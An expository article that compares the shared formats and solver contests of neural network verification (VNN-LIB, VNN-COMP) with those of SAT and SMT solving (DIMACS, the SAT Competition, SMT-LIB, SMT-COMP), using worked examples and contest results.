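# Shared formats and solver contests in neural network verification: VNN-LIB, VNN-COMP and their SAT and SMT models

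## The verification problem and what a solver contest needs

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property on every input in some region, or to find an input on which the property fails. Testing can find failures but cannot rule them out, because even a network with two input variables accepts far more points than anyone could test. Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers. Much of the interest in them comes from safety-critical uses such as aircraft control, where one overlooked input can matter.

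Since 2020 the field has held a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Since 2021 its entrants have read their problems from two shared file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property. Two older fields, SAT and SMT solving, have long had standard formats and regular contests. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has some choice of true and false for its variables that makes it true. SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, is the same problem for formulas that also contain arithmetic or other data with a fixed meaning. People who build SAT solvers often give the formats and contests part of the credit for how fast the solvers improved. It is less clear whether shared formats have done as much for neural network verification.

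### Turning a property into a search

A verification problem starts from a network N, which maps a list of input numbers x to a list of output numbers N(x). A precondition picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition describes acceptable outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the property as an implication:

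> For all x: if x meets the precondition, then N(x) meets the postcondition.

Verifiers look for an exception, so what they receive is the negation:

> There is an x that meets the precondition while N(x) does not meet the postcondition.

Exactly one of these statements is true. An x that satisfies the negated statement is a counterexample, and the query is the set of constraints that such an x must meet. The names of the answers come from SAT solving. A verifier returns sat if a counterexample exists, so the property is false, and unsat if none exists, so the property is proven. These names can be confusing at first because unsat is usually the answer an engineer wants. A verifier that can establish neither returns unknown or times out.

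### A network with two hidden neurons

The following network is small enough to check by hand:

```
h1 = relu(x0 + x1)
h2 = relu(x0 - x1)
y  = h1 - h2
```

Here relu(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU neuron is active and outputs z when z is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 when z is negative. The precondition is that x0 and x1 both lie in [0, 1]. Property A is that y stays below 2.5, and property B is that y stays below 1.5. The query for A therefore consists of the two input ranges plus the constraint y ≥ 2.5, and the query for B uses y ≥ 1.5 instead.

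Property B is false. At the point (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so y is 2. The correct answer is sat, with (1, 1) as the counterexample. Counterexamples fill about 9% of the input square, so ten points drawn at random would miss all of them more than a third of the time. A program that answered unsat because all ten samples satisfied the property would be wrong.

Property A is true, and no number of samples can show it. That takes an argument that covers the whole square at once.

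### Bounds, and what to do when they are too loose

Such arguments usually come from bound propagation. The verifier starts from the input ranges and computes, layer by layer, a range that encloses every value each quantity can take. Adding the ranges [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and subtracting the second from the first gives [a − d, b − c]. The first column of ranges below is for the full square, and the other two are for the halves made by cutting the square in half along x0.

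| Quantity | Full square | x0 in [0, 0.5] | x0 in [0.5, 1] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x0 + x1 | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 2] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 2] |
| x0 − x1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| h2 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| y | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 2] |

On the full square y lies in [−1, 2], so it can never reach 2.5. This proves property A, and the answer is unsat.

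This range is wider than the true range of y, which is [0, 2]. For y to equal −1, h1 would have to be 0 while h2 is 1, but h1 is 0 only at (0, 0) and h2 is 1 only at (1, 0). Interval arithmetic misses this because it ignores the connection between the two neurons. As a result, the bound of −1 is too weak to prove that y stays above −0.75, even though it does.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem and bounding each piece separately. In the table, y is at least −0.5 on each half of the square, so one split is enough for the proof. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) sets out the general loop. The verifier takes a region from its list, splits it, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest output in each piece. If the lower bound is high enough, the piece needs no more work. The output at any input in the piece is an upper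 bound on the minimum, so the same loop can include a quick search for counterexamples. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues showed that several earlier verification methods were special cases of this scheme.

The verifier can split on a neuron instead of an input. In the small network, x0 + x1 is never negative, so only h2 needs a split. If x0 ≤ x1, h2 is 0 and y = x0 + x1. If x0 ≥ x1, then y = (x0 + x1) − (x0 − x1) = 2·x1. Both formulas are linear and stay between 0 and 2, which gives the exact range of y.

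Verification is hard because n undecided neurons can produce 2^n cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear properties by translating SAT formulas into networks. No known method avoids exponential time on the worst instances of such a problem. In practice, solvers often have fewer cases to check, because tighter bounds after a split can settle other neurons without splitting on them. In the *Reluplex* experiments, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for bounds to fix all the rest as active or inactive.

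A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound if we ignore rounding error, but they are incomplete, as the −0.75 example shows. Splitting on neurons and solving each linear case exactly makes the procedure complete, because a finite network has finitely many cases.

Not all entrants to the contest are both sound and complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a tool called SuperSimple that first searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. If the bounds do not suffice, it returns unknown, so it is incomplete by design. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the output range from sampled and optimised inputs. Any error in this estimate makes the range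 too narrow, and the tool's developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Aircraft advisories and perturbed images

A contest problem, or instance, consists of a network, a query and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Two kinds of instance are common in this field.

The older kind comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a lookup table of over 2 GB that mapped sensor readings to advice, and they explored replacing it with neural networks that would fit into less than 3 MB. The result was 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear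 of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determines the advice.

Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties of these networks. Property 3, for example, concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its precondition limits the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the bearing to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and sets minimum speeds for both aircraft. The postcondition requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. The query keeps the input ranges but requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score.

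A sat answer on these instances does not always mean that the network is faulty, because verification only establishes whether the written property holds. Someone still has to decide whether it was the right property. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated property 2, under which "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored option for a distant, slow intruder. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table.

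The ACAS Xu networks were hard for the tools of 2017. Katz and colleagues gave general-purpose solvers four hours for each of eight simple queries. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Their program, Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLU neurons directly, solved all eight. But it needed nearly 110 hours in total to prove property 1 on 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

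In VNN-COMP, the benchmark has 186 instances: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and the other six on one network each. In 2026, every instance had a time limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violated. SuperSimple, which doesn't use splitting, proved 54. The contest winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the same library for bound propagation but adds branch and bound, and it proved all 139. The winner also ran on a machine with a graphics processor, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much splitting helps.

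Image robustness is the other standard kind. The network is a classifier that assigns a score to each label, and the label with the highest score is its prediction. The precondition takes one image and allows each pixel value to change by at most a small amount ε. The postcondition is that the label stays the same. A counterexample is a slightly altered image on which some other label scores at least as high as the right one, so the query has one alternative for each wrong label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives the network 3,072 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

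The two kinds also differ in how useful a proof is. An ACAS Xu property covers a region that means something to an aviation engineer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call such properties domain-specific. They call robustness geometric because its definition depends only on distances between inputs, not on what the inputs mean. A robustness proof for one photograph does not establish robustness for another. But robustness instances are easy to produce, since any labelled image yields one.

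They are also far from solved. The best tool in 2026 settled 160 of 200 instances in a benchmark built on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. On a harder robustness benchmark, the best tool settled 38 of 60 instances. The benchmark's proposer had deliberately included instances that α,β-CROWN could not finish in 1,000 seconds.

### Five needs of a contest

A fair contest between solvers or verifiers needs common input and answer formats, a way to check the answers, comparable hardware, and problems that the winner did not choose.

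Without a common input format, each tool's developers have to translate every problem themselves, and nobody can be sure that two tools worked on the same problem. For neural networks, the format has to cover both the property and the network. Translation errors are easy to make and hard to notice. If a tool reads the constraint in property B as y ≤ 1.5 instead of y ≥ 1.5, it will still return sat, with a valid solution to the wrong query.

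The answer format has to cover counterexamples as well as the words sat and unsat. A counterexample is a list of numbers, and a program can check it only if the format specifies which number belongs to which input. VNN-COMP used shared problem formats from 2021 but, according to Brix and colleagues, had no standard format for counterexamples until 2022.

A sat answer is much easier to check than an unsat answer. If nine verifiers returned unsat for property B and a tenth returned (1, 1), one evaluation of the network would show that the tenth was right. An unsat answer includes no such point to test, so unless the verifier also produces a proof that another program can check, the organisers' best chance of catching a mistake is a counterexample from a rival verifier. An unsound verifier can therefore appear sound until someone finds a counterexample it missed. SobolBox returned 115 unsat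 answers on ACAS Xu in 2026 without a penalty, but then received two penalties on a benchmark of image-generating networks.

Hardware affects the results because every instance has a time limit, and a faster machine can solve instances that would time out on a slower one. In the first VNN-COMP, the teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 GB of memory. Brix and colleagues therefore consider that year's results incomparable. Using identical machines would not obviously solve the problem, since some verifiers are written for graphics processors and others are not.

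The choice of problems may be the hardest of the five to get right. Brix and colleagues note that dozens of papers on neural network verification appear every year, many with their own new benchmarks, and that authors may put more effort into tuning their own method for those benchmarks than into tuning its rivals. A contest can take the choice away from any single team and keep the exact instances secret until the tools are final. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that participants had to finalize their tools' settings before the final test sets became public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

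The choice of benchmark instances can affect results even when nobody intends to favour a tool. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the CIFAR-100 benchmark and, to make it harder, removed every image that CROWN, a basic form of bound propagation, could already verify. SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and an optimised version of it, proved none of the remaining instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

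## SAT solving: the DIMACS format and the SAT Competition

SAT solving had a proposed common input format by 1993 and a regular contest from 2002. The contest's organisers have since found some way to meet each of the five needs above. The format is small enough to explain in full.

### Clauses as lists of integers

SAT solvers read formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a CNF formula joins clauses with "and". An assignment solves the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. This formula has three clauses:

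> (a or not b) and (b or c) and (not a or not c)

The DIMACS format takes its name from a research centre at Rutgers University in the United States. It replaces variable names with numbers and writes negation as a minus sign:

```
c a is 1, b is 2, c is 3
p cnf 3 3
1 -2 0
2 3 0
-1 -3 0
```

The first line starts with `c`, which marks a comment. The second specifies a CNF formula with three variables and three clauses. Each remaining line holds one clause, and the 0 marks its end, so `1 -2 0` means (a or not b), `2 3 0` means (b or c) and `-1 -3 0` means (not a or not c).

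One solution is a = b = true and c = false. The first clause holds because a is true, the second because b is true, and the third because c is false. A program can check a solution like this in one pass through the file, however long the solver took to find it. Solvers print it in almost the same notation:

```
s SATISFIABLE
v 1 2 -3 0
```

The format has no types, operators or nesting, so a programmer can write a parser for it in an afternoon, and different parsers are unlikely to interpret the same file differently. Whoever produces the file has to translate the problem into clauses, so the same solver can work on chip design and timetabling without new features for either. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, credit the format's stability with making it much easier to run solvers from different decades on the same problems.

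The simplicity of DIMACS has drawbacks. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) note that people find DIMACS formulas, solutions and proofs hard to read, and ask whether solvers should accept text as well as numbers. Reading errors have also occurred despite the simple format. When Fichte and colleagues ran a modern solver on SATLIB, an older public library of about 50,000 instances, it reported input errors on 6,399. Some old solvers had a fixed maximum clause length and silently truncated longer clauses, according to Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*.

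### From the DIMACS challenge to a regular contest

The first SAT contest took place in 1992, before there was a standard format. The second DIMACS challenge, in 1992 and 1993, invited work on several hard computational problems, including SAT. Fichte and colleagues trace the DIMACS format to a 1993 proposal by Johnson and Trick. 241 SAT instances from the challenge are still available, and a modern solver finishes almost all of them in under a second.

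Laurent Simon and Daniel Le Berre began the current series of SAT Competitions in 2002. Codel and colleagues count 17 competitions since then, plus five smaller "SAT Races" and one "SAT Challenge" in the years between. Entry rules were much looser in the early contests than they are now. According to *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), entrants did not have to publish their source code or even a working program.

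### The present rules

The contest now has several tracks, which differ mainly in hardware. These were the limits in 2026:

| Track | Hardware per solver | Time limit | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | sequential, 32 GB of memory | 5,000 s | solution or proof |
| Parallel | 64 virtual cores, 256 GB | 1,000 s | solution |
| Cloud | 800 cores | 200 s | solution |

The first two rows follow the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, and the Cloud figures come from *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that competed. The Main track winner solved 276 instances, the Parallel winner 300 and the only qualified Cloud entrant 301. All entrants in a track get the same hardware, unlike those in the first VNN-COMP.

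Entrants supply many of the problems. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each Main Track team must submit 20 instances that no earlier contest has used. At least ten must take MiniSat, a well-known older solver, more than a minute to solve and the team's own solver no more than an hour. The organisers then draw a set from all the submissions. In 2025 the 400 instances were 184 new submissions, 116 older ones that no contest had used, and 100 from an "Anniversary track". No participant could contribute more than 20. In 2026 the organisers published their selection script a month before submissions closed, so entrants could see how it worked (SAT Competition, 2026).

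The ranking uses PAR-2, a penalised run time. A solved instance counts as the time the solver took, and an unsolved one as twice the time limit, which is 10,000 seconds in the Main Track. The contest's track page describes the score as a sum, while the PB26 competition (2026), a contest for a related kind of solver, defines it as an average. The ranking is the same either way because all solvers run on the same instances.

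In 2025 the Main Track winner solved 327 of 400 instances and scored 2,264.73, which must be an average in seconds per instance. The 73 unsolved instances account for 1,825 seconds of that score. The other 440 or so come from the solved instances, which took about 538 seconds each. Unsolved instances therefore account for most of the score, but speed can still decide a close race. On the satisfiable instances of that year's Parallel Track, the winner solved 171, one fewer than the third-placed solver, but was faster.

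Entrants must also release their source code for research use and describe their methods. They may not simply bundle solvers by different groups, except in the Cloud Track. A wrong answer disqualifies the solver. This rule is easy to enforce when the answer comes with a solution, but unsat answers need a different kind of check.

### Proving that no solution exists

The following four clauses have no solution, because each one rules out one of the four ways to assign a and b:

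1. (a or b)
2. (a or not b)
3. (not a or b)
4. (not a or not b)

A clausal proof adds clauses, each justified by the ones before it, until it reaches the empty clause, which contains no literals and so cannot be true.

The first step adds the clause (a). To check it, suppose that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, and clause 2 forces b to be false. That is a contradiction, so (a) follows. The second step adds the empty clause. Now a must be true, so clause 3 forces b to be true while clause 4 forces it to be false. The whole proof takes two lines in the DIMACS notation, where the second line is an empty clause:

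```
1 0
0
```

This check is called reverse unit propagation (RUP). A "unit" is a clause with only one literal left that could still be true, so that literal must be true. The checker assumes that the new clause is false and follows these forced values, without guessing, until they contradict each other.

Most modern solvers can write such proofs with little extra work, because the clauses they learn while searching, listed in order, make up most of the proof. These solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), in which the solver guesses values for variables, follows the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, learns a clause that rules out the cause. In the example, a solver that guesses a = false finds that clauses 1 and 2 then contradict each other, and learns the clause (a).

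The 2013 SAT Competition accepted RUP and one other proof format in special tracks. The 2014 competition used DRAT, a more general format. DRAT proofs can delete clauses that the solver no longer needs, which keeps checking manageable. They can also add some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as this cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. Solvers need such steps for some of the methods they use to simplify formulas.

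Later formats make the checker's work easier. In LRAT, each line also lists the earlier clauses that justify it. The example then becomes:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line derives clause 5, which is (a), from clauses 1 and 2. The second derives the empty clause from clauses 5, 3 and 4. The checker no longer has to search for the relevant clauses among possibly millions of others.

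Proofs became mandatory in the Main Track in 2016, according to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025). Since 2023, entrants have been able to choose between several checkers, including some that are formally verified. In 2025, the time limit for checking was 45,000 seconds per instance, nine times the limit for solving, and an instance counted as unsolved if checking ran out of time. Codel and colleagues report that checking usually takes about as long as solving, and ask whether a future track should count both. In 2013 and 2014, a solver whose proof was rejected lost only that instance, but an incorrect proof now disqualifies the solver.

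The proof requirement restricts which methods can compete. The organisers therefore run an Experimental Track for techniques that cannot yet produce proofs, but entrants win an award there only if they outperform one of the top three Main Track solvers. The Parallel Track does not require proofs. SAtRes entered a version of its parallel solver that checked proofs as it ran, and it did much worse than the group's main entry. That version also used a different underlying solver, so checking may not explain the whole gap. SAT proofs involve only true and false values, so checkers avoid the rounding errors that complicate proof certificates for neural networks.

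### Past winners on one machine

Contest results from different years are hard to compare because the problems and machines change, so Biere and colleagues reran past winners on identical hardware. They wanted to answer a claim that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades. Prominent proponents of that claim included João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who created GRASP, the solver that introduced clause learning in the 1990s.

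The team repaired old source code so it would run on modern systems, then gave each solver 5,000 seconds per instance on processors from 2016. It used benchmark sets from six contests between 2002 and 2022 and kept the results for each set separate. The selection below, from Biere and colleagues' published tables, gives the number of instances solved.

| Solver and year | 2011 set (300) | 2019 set (400) | 2022 set (400) |
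| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRASP, 1997 | 35 | 2 | 7 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 103 | 32 | 47 |
| MiniSat, 2005 | 153 | 133 | 135 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 193 | 178 | 190 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 212 | 187 | 191 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 217 | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 242 | 258 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 249 | 256 | 281 |

Newer solvers do better, but progress has been uneven. Biere and colleagues describe slow improvement in most years, with a jump every three to five. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. But on the 2022 set, the 2011 winner solved just one more instance than the 2008 version of MiniSat.

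Laurent Simon had suggested that the way recent contests choose problems might favour recent solvers. The results on the 2011 set answer part of this objection, since the newer solvers also win there. But the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 78% as many instances as the 2022 winner on the 2011 set and 68% as many on the 2022 set, so the newest problems may make the gains look larger.

Solvers that do well in the contest do not always do well in other uses. One example is MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. MaxSAT programs typically call a SAT solver many times on slightly different formulas. Biere and colleagues cite work by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who found that the contest winners of 2016 to 2020 were no better than MiniSat for this purpose, except on two families of problems. But on a different task that also involves repeated calls, the newer solver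 CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin.

### New solvers on old hardware

The Museum holds the hardware constant, so it cannot show how much of the progress users saw came from faster computers. To separate the effects of hardware and solvers, Fichte and colleagues ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and on a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 instances.

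| Solver and year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRASP, 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat, 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The main comparison was between new solvers on the old machine and old solvers on the new one. The new solvers solved an average of 94 instances and the old ones 80. Both teams solved 124 instances in total, counting an instance as solved if any of a team's three solvers solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

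Better hardware and better solvers also seem to reinforce each other. Old solvers on the old machine solved 53 instances on average. New hardware alone added 27 and new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. Developers tune their programs for the machines they have, so some of the value of a new algorithm appears only on new hardware.

Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus" because Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. They found that zChaff had reported a solution to an unsatisfiable instance within 0.1 seconds, and they counted several other conflicting answers in both teams. They argue that correcting these errors would make the new solvers look considerably better. They also object to the small and unusual benchmark set. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, though correcting the known errors seems to strengthen the case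 for algorithms.

### What came before the contest

The regular contest cannot account for all of this progress, because it began only in 2002, after a few isolated contests in the 1990s. GRASP appeared in 1996. Chaff followed in 2001 with a quick way to detect when a clause forces a value and a fast rule for choosing the next variable to guess. Nearly all later solvers adopted both kinds of technique.

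These early ideas were also among the most important. Fichte and colleagues ran a set of solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. On the 2019 machine, Knuth's version of the older backtracking method solved 4 of the 200 instances, and his clause-learning version solved 98. Simplifying the formulas beforehand also helped, raising the older method's total to 45, but clause learning became the core of later solvers.

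The shared format fits the timeline better, since Johnson and Trick proposed it before GRASP and Chaff appeared. It let researchers exchange test problems and run each other's programs without translation. But the format may have had an effect later than its proposal date suggests, because Codel and colleagues date solvers' use of DIMACS only to the early 2000s. Neither the Museum nor the Time Leap Challenge tests what would have happened without a common format.

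The contest can more plausibly be credited with refining and spreading ideas after 2002, because its public results each summer showed which additions were worth copying. The first winner, Limmat, followed Chaff's ideas while Chaff's source code was unavailable. In 2005, MiniSat combined with a separate program for simplifying formulas won by a large margin, and many later winners copied this approach. From 2016 to 2019, different groups took turns extending the same solver, MapleSAT, and one of these extensions won each year.

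Open code, which did not depend entirely on the contest, made this copying much easier. In 2003, before the contest required entrants to publish their code, MiniSat's developers set out to write a compact, readable solver for the community. MiniSat's successors include Glucose and, through Glucose, MapleSAT. In 2026 Armin Biere received an award for open-source solvers that many winners had built on (University of Freiburg, *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*, 2026). The contest, the format and the code developed together, and there is no similar SAT community without one of them to compare against. Most plausibly, the contest helped CDCL solvers improve faster after they had been invented.

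### Tuning and small changes

Developers test new ideas on problems from past contests, so they may tune their solvers to those problems. In the Museum's results, the 2022 winner, which builds on the 2021 winner, solved four to six more instances than its predecessor on each of the sets from 2011, 2019, 2020 and 2021. On the 2022 set, which its developers had not seen, it solved 281 instances and its predecessor solved 284. This pattern is consistent with tuning, but the differences are too small to prove it.

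A group of contest organisers met in October 2025 to discuss contests across automated reasoning. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports their concerns. Benchmarks often come from areas where existing tools already do well, or from a small group of contributors. Different mixtures of problems can produce different rankings, and repeated use of the same sets encourages overfitting. The participants recommended rotating the benchmarks and asking entrants to submit their own, both of which the SAT Competition does. They also wanted more credit for people who collect good problems. These measures don't remove the incentive to tune solvers to the benchmarks, but new instances make tuning less rewarding.

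A related complaint is that the contest rewards small changes to an existing winner. In 2025 the top three solvers in the Main Track were all versions of Kissat, a solver from Biere's group, and solved 327, 321 and 317 instances. At the organisers' meeting, Lars Kotthoff argued that ranking solvers by individual performance overvalues such near-copies and undervalues solvers with a small but distinctive strength. He proposed the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit within a group.

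Suppose that solver A solves 100 instances, a near-copy of A solves the same 100 plus one more, and solver B solves 20 others that neither of them solves. Counting solved instances gives A 100, the copy 101 and B 20. If each solver is credited only with the instances that no other solver solves, A gets 0, the copy gets 1 and B gets 20, even though the 100 shared instances would go unsolved if both A and its copy were removed. The Shapley value splits the credit for each instance equally among the solvers that solve it, so A gets 50, the copy 51 and B 20. The copy still comes first, but by a smaller margin over B.

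Since 2009 many contests have included a "hack track", in which entrants make minor modifications to a given solver, at first MiniSat and later CaDiCaL. The SAT Competition's organisers explain in an earlier edition of its *Competition Tracks* that this makes it easier for students to enter and helps the community "to isolate the actual causes of improvements". A difference in results is much easier to explain when two programs differ in only a few lines than when both were written from scratch.

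Automated tuning could make both problems worse, because a program can try far more small changes than a person. In 2026 the organisers put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers into separate sub-tracks with their own awards and made them ineligible for the regular prizes.

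## SMT solving: SMT-LIB and SMT-COMP

SMT formulas can contain arithmetic, so a user can write the two-neuron network from the first section almost directly, without first encoding it in true/false variables. SMT-LIB is the standard format for these formulas, and SMT-COMP is the field's annual contest.

The SMT-LIB format and the SMT-COMP contest developed together, whereas in SAT solving the format preceded the regular contest by nine years. According to SMT-LIB's *Credits*, Silvio Ranise and Cesare Tinelli started the SMT-LIB initiative in 2002. In July 2003, Tinelli announced a first detailed proposal for the language in *SMT-LIB format* (Tinelli, 2003). The idea of a contest came out of discussions about SMT-LIB at a 2004 workshop, and the first SMT-COMP took place in 2005. One of its goals was to collect problems in the new format, and SMT-COMP (2026) still lists support for the SMT-LIB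 project among its aims.

### Sorts, theories and logics

Every variable in a DIMACS file is either true or false. In SMT-LIB, each variable has a sort, or type. Common sorts are Bool, Int and Real, and users can combine them, for example into an array of real numbers indexed by integers. A formula that adds a number to a truth value is malformed, so a solver can reject it before searching for a solution.

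A theory defines what the symbols mean. *Reals* (Tinelli, 2010) defines the theory of real numbers, in which the sort Real contains all the real numbers and each decimal stands for exactly the number it names. So 0.1 is one tenth, not the nearest floating-point number. Functions in SMT-LIB must return a value for every input, so 1/0 has a value, but the theory does not specify which one. The formula 1/0 = 5 is therefore satisfiable, and a solver that answers unsat is wrong. Without such a rule, two carefully written solvers could give opposite answers to the same file.

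These definitions are only partly formal. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) requires a machine-readable list of a theory's sorts and functions when that list is finite, but the theory's meaning is written in mathematical English for human readers.

A logic combines one or more theories with a restriction on the formulas. The names are abbreviations: QF_LRA is quantifier-free ("QF") linear ("L") real arithmetic ("RA"). "Quantifier-free" means that the formula contains no "for all" or "there exists". SMT-LIB's *Logics* gives a practical reason for having them, which is that faster, specialised methods exist for some restricted kinds of formula. A developer can support one logic and ignore the rest. These three logics all concern real numbers:

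| Logic | Typical constraint | Networks it can express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QF_RDL | x − y < 3 | almost none, since a neuron usually adds weighted inputs |
| QF_LRA | 0.7·x + 2·y ≤ 3 | ReLU networks |
| QF_NRA | x·y ≤ 3 | also networks that multiply two computed values |

None of the three can express a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, because its formula uses the exponential function, which the theory of reals does not include.

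### The small network as a script

The following script encodes the network and checks both of its properties. Text after a semicolon is a comment, and the comments here show the solver's answers.

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x0 Real)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0))
(define-fun h1 () Real (relu (+ x0 x1)))
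(define-fun h2 () Real (relu (- x0 x1)))
(define-fun y () Real (- h1 h2))
(assert (<= 0.0 x0 1.0))
(assert (<= 0.0 x1 1.0))
(push 1)
(assert (>= y 2.5))
(check-sat)           ; unsat
(pop 1)
(assert (>= y 1.5))
(check-sat)           ; sat
(get-value (x0 x1))   ; for example ((x0 1.0) (x1 1.0))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so `(+ x0 x1)` means x0 + x1. The operator `ite`, which every SMT-LIB theory includes, means "if-then-else", so `relu` returns z if z is greater than 0 and returns 0 otherwise. The `define-fun` lines only introduce abbreviations, so the only unknowns are x0 and x1.

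The first two assertions are the precondition. The command `push` marks a point in the script, and `pop` removes everything asserted since that point. The script can therefore check property A, remove the constraint y ≥ 2.5 and check property B without repeating the network. Software that calls a solver thousands of times on similar formulas relies on these commands. Version 2.0 of the language added them in 2010. In the previous version, a problem file was essentially one formula.

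The weights of this network are 1 and −1, so they appear only as plus and minus signs. A weight of 0.7 on `x0` would be written as `(* 0.7 x0)`. *QF_LRA* (Tinelli, 2010) permits multiplication only when one factor is a constant and the other a declared variable. In a deeper network, each neuron would therefore need a declared variable and an equation that defines it.

The script contains everything a solver needs, including the network. This is convenient for a network with two neurons, but an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and all of them would have to go into the script. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) say the crucial difference between the two formats is that VNN-LIB, which borrows SMT-LIB's bracketed syntax, leaves the network in a separate file. They describe this choice as deliberate, so that the verifier can work on the file that engineers will deploy.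 With an SMT-LIB script, a proof concerns the translated network, and a mistake in the translation can make the proof worthless. But SMT-LIB fixes the meaning of the whole query, while the meaning of a VNN-LIB query also depends on the format of the network file.

Even if the translation is perfect, the script describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks usually round after every operation. SMT-LIB also has a theory of floating-point numbers that can express this rounding, but the script above does not use it.

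### Divisions, samples and recorded answers

SMT-COMP groups related logics into divisions, each with its own winner (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*). A solver enters only the divisions it can handle, and a division runs only if at least two teams enter it. The 2026 rules give each solver a four-core processor, about 30 GB of memory and 20 minutes per instance, except in the Parallel Track, which uses a much larger machine.

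The instances, which SMT researchers call benchmarks, come from the SMT-LIB library, which holds more than 400,000 of them. Running every solver on all of them would take too long, so the organisers first remove easy instances, then take all that remain in a small logic and a sample from a large one. A logic with 10,000 instances contributes 1,400. Even with sampling, the 2025 contest used almost ten years of processor time.

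SMT-COMP draws its problems from a public library, whereas the SAT Competition requires entrants to submit unpublished ones. In 2026 the organisers used the previous year's release of the library so that all teams had the same chance to see it. Entrants do not know which problems will be sampled, and a program slightly rewrites each file so that solvers cannot recognise it. These steps stop solvers from looking up stored answers, but do much less to stop developers from tuning their solvers to the kinds of problem in the library.

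Each instance in the library has a recorded status of sat, unsat or unknown. The rewriting program deletes the status before the solver receives the file. An answer that contradicts the status counts as an error. Each division ranks solvers by errors first, so a solver with one error and 900 correct answers finishes below a solver with no errors and 10 correct answers. The SAT Competition is stricter and disqualifies a solver for an error.

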